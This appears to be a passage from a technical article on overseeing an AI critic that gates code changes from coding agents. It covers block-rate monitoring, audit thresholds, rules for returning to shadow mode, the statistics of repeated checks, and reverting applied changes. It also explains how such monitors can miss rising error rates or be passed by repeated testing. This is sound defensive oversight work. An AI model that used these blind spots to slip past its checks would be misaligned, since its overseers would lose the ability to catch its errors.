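Audits are slow, but the team can calculate the critic's block rate daily without labels. Critic A blocks 70% of bad changes and 5% of good ones, so when 5% of changes are bad, its block rate is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.25%.

Suppose the block rate rises to 12%. If the critic's error rates haven't changed, the formula for estimating a base rate from the pass rate gives:

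π = (0.95 − 0.88) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 10.8%

The share of bad changes has more than doubled, to 10.8%, and the critic still passes 30% of them. Bad changes therefore make up 0.108 × 0.30 / 0.88 = 3.7% of those applied, up from 1.6%. More bad changes are getting through even as the block rate rises, so a rising block rate alone doesn't show that the gate is protecting the codebase.

The critic may instead have become stricter, which is less serious. If it blocked 9% of good changes instead of 5%, its block rate would also be about 12%, but the applied error rate would stay near 1.7%. Reviewers can distinguish the two cases by the share of blocked changes that are bad, which is normally about 42% for Critic A. That share rises to 63% if bad changes have become more common and falls to 29% if the critic has become stricter.

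With 400 changes a week, the block rate would usually vary between about 5.5% and 11% by chance alone. Small movements therefore mean little, but a rate of 12% in one week is a good reason to look more closely.

The applied error rate can rise while the block rate stays steady. Suppose a new coding agent makes subtler mistakes, so that 7.2% of changes are bad and Critic A passes half of the bad ones instead of 30%. The block rate would still be 8.25%, and 44% of blocked changes would be bad, almost the same as before. But the applied error rate would have risen from 1.6% to 3.9%, and only the audit sample would reveal the increase. The block rate is useful for deciding when to run an extra audit, but it can't replace the regular ones.

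### Rules for returning to shadow mode

Before turning on automatic application, a team should write down the conditions for turning it off. If it waits until something goes wrong to decide what counts as trouble, it will find reasons to carry on. Four conditions matter most.

1. **The audit crosses its limit.** Suppose Critic B has a true applied error rate of 0.3%, the limit is 1.25%, and the team audits 300 changes a month. It could return to shadow mode whenever an audit finds four or more bad changes. The chance of a false alarm would be about 1% each month. If the true rate rose to 2%, each audit would have an 85% chance of detecting it.
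2. **A serious incident occurs.** The team withdraws authority first and looks for the cause afterwards. In Utah's acne pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system immediately returns to full physician review.
3. **The model or prompt changes.** The old test covers only the old version.
4. **A new source of changes appears.** This could be a new coding agent, template or repository. Only changes from that source need to return to shadow mode.

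The third rule is the easiest to neglect, because a newer model is usually better on average. Under Ona's policy, swapping the model is a material change, and the Head of Product Design and Engineering must approve any change to the prompt or criteria. Stark argues that good governance matters more than the choice of model and the system would still work after a swap. The approval process would still work, but the false-pass rate could be quite different. Rewind's formal assessment lists 13 risks, including a model upgrade that quietly weakens its reviewer's judgement.

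AWS's guidance for teams that build AI agents, *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, recommends testing prompt and configuration changes offline and then releasing them gradually. It also recommends an alarm for failures in the monitoring itself. Such an alarm matters for audits because, if the job that sends changes to auditors breaks, they will have nothing to label and the audit will show no bad changes. The team should treat an audit with too few labels as failed.

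A return to shadow mode need not last as long as the first period. After a prompt change, the team can run the old and new versions side by side on the same changes and label the ones on which they disagree. The old version can keep gating automatic changes during the comparison, unless it caused the problem that prompted the return.

### Checking the same data repeatedly

A team eager to switch on automatic application may check the results every week, which is another way of extending a test until the critic passes.

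Suppose the limit is 1% and a critic's true applied error rate is exactly 1%, so it should fail. The team first checks after 299 passed changes and accepts the critic if none is bad. Otherwise, it continues to 473 changes and accepts the critic if at most one is bad. If the critic fails again, the team continues to 628 and allows at most two. Each check alone has a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the critic, but the three together have a risk of about 9%.

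The Bonferroni correction works here too. With three planned checks, the first would require 408 clean changes instead of 299. A team that wants a continuously updated display can use sequential tests, which statisticians developed in the 1940s for inspecting manufactured goods and which are designed for checking after every item.

Restarting the count after each bad change is worse. On any single attempt, a critic with a 2% error rate has less than a 1% chance of passing 239 changes with none bad. But if the team keeps restarting, the critic will eventually succeed, after about 6,200 passed changes on average.

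Repeated checks also cause false alarms after automatic application is switched on. In Critic B's audits, a monthly risk of slightly over 1% adds up to about 15% over a year. These false alarms are a much smaller problem than unjustified promotions, because an unnecessary return to shadow mode only takes some reviewing time, while an unjustified promotion lets bad changes through until someone notices. It therefore makes sense to require strong evidence for promotion and much less for withdrawal.

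### Undoing what the gate has already applied

Returning to shadow mode stops the gate from applying more changes, but it doesn't undo the ones already applied. Suppose Critic A reviewed 400 candidate changes a week, and its applied error rate was 3.7% for four weeks before anyone noticed. The gate would have applied about 1,400 of the 1,600 candidates, and about 52 of those would have been bad. Reverting all the applied changes would also remove about 1,350 good ones, and later work may depend on many of them.

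To narrow the search, the team needs a record, for each applied change, of the critic's version, prompt and score, the agent or template that produced the change, and the files it touched. If the fault came from one template, the team can revert only that template's changes. Otherwise it can start by reviewing the changes with the lowest passing scores and those that could do the most harm. At Rewind, a single query lists every change the AI approved in a quarter. A waiting period and daily caps, like RADAR's, would leave fewer changes to search through.

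Reverts need a separate, fast route so that a critic the team no longer trusts can't delay them. A person still has to repair any damage the change caused. If the gate had applied the invoice edit, the team would have to remove the three lines and then find and enter every invoice the job had skipped.

Reviewers also have to be able to take the work back. At Ona, the number of pull requests written by people and merged in four weeks rose from 1,316 to 4,149 after the AI began approving changes, while the number of contributors grew only from 39 to 43. If all these changes needed human review again, each contributor would have about 24 a week to read, compared with 8 before. A team that can't handle such an increase will be reluctant to turn off automatic approval, so it needs a plan for slowing its coding agents at the same time. It can test the plan by turning the gate off for a day before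 it has to.
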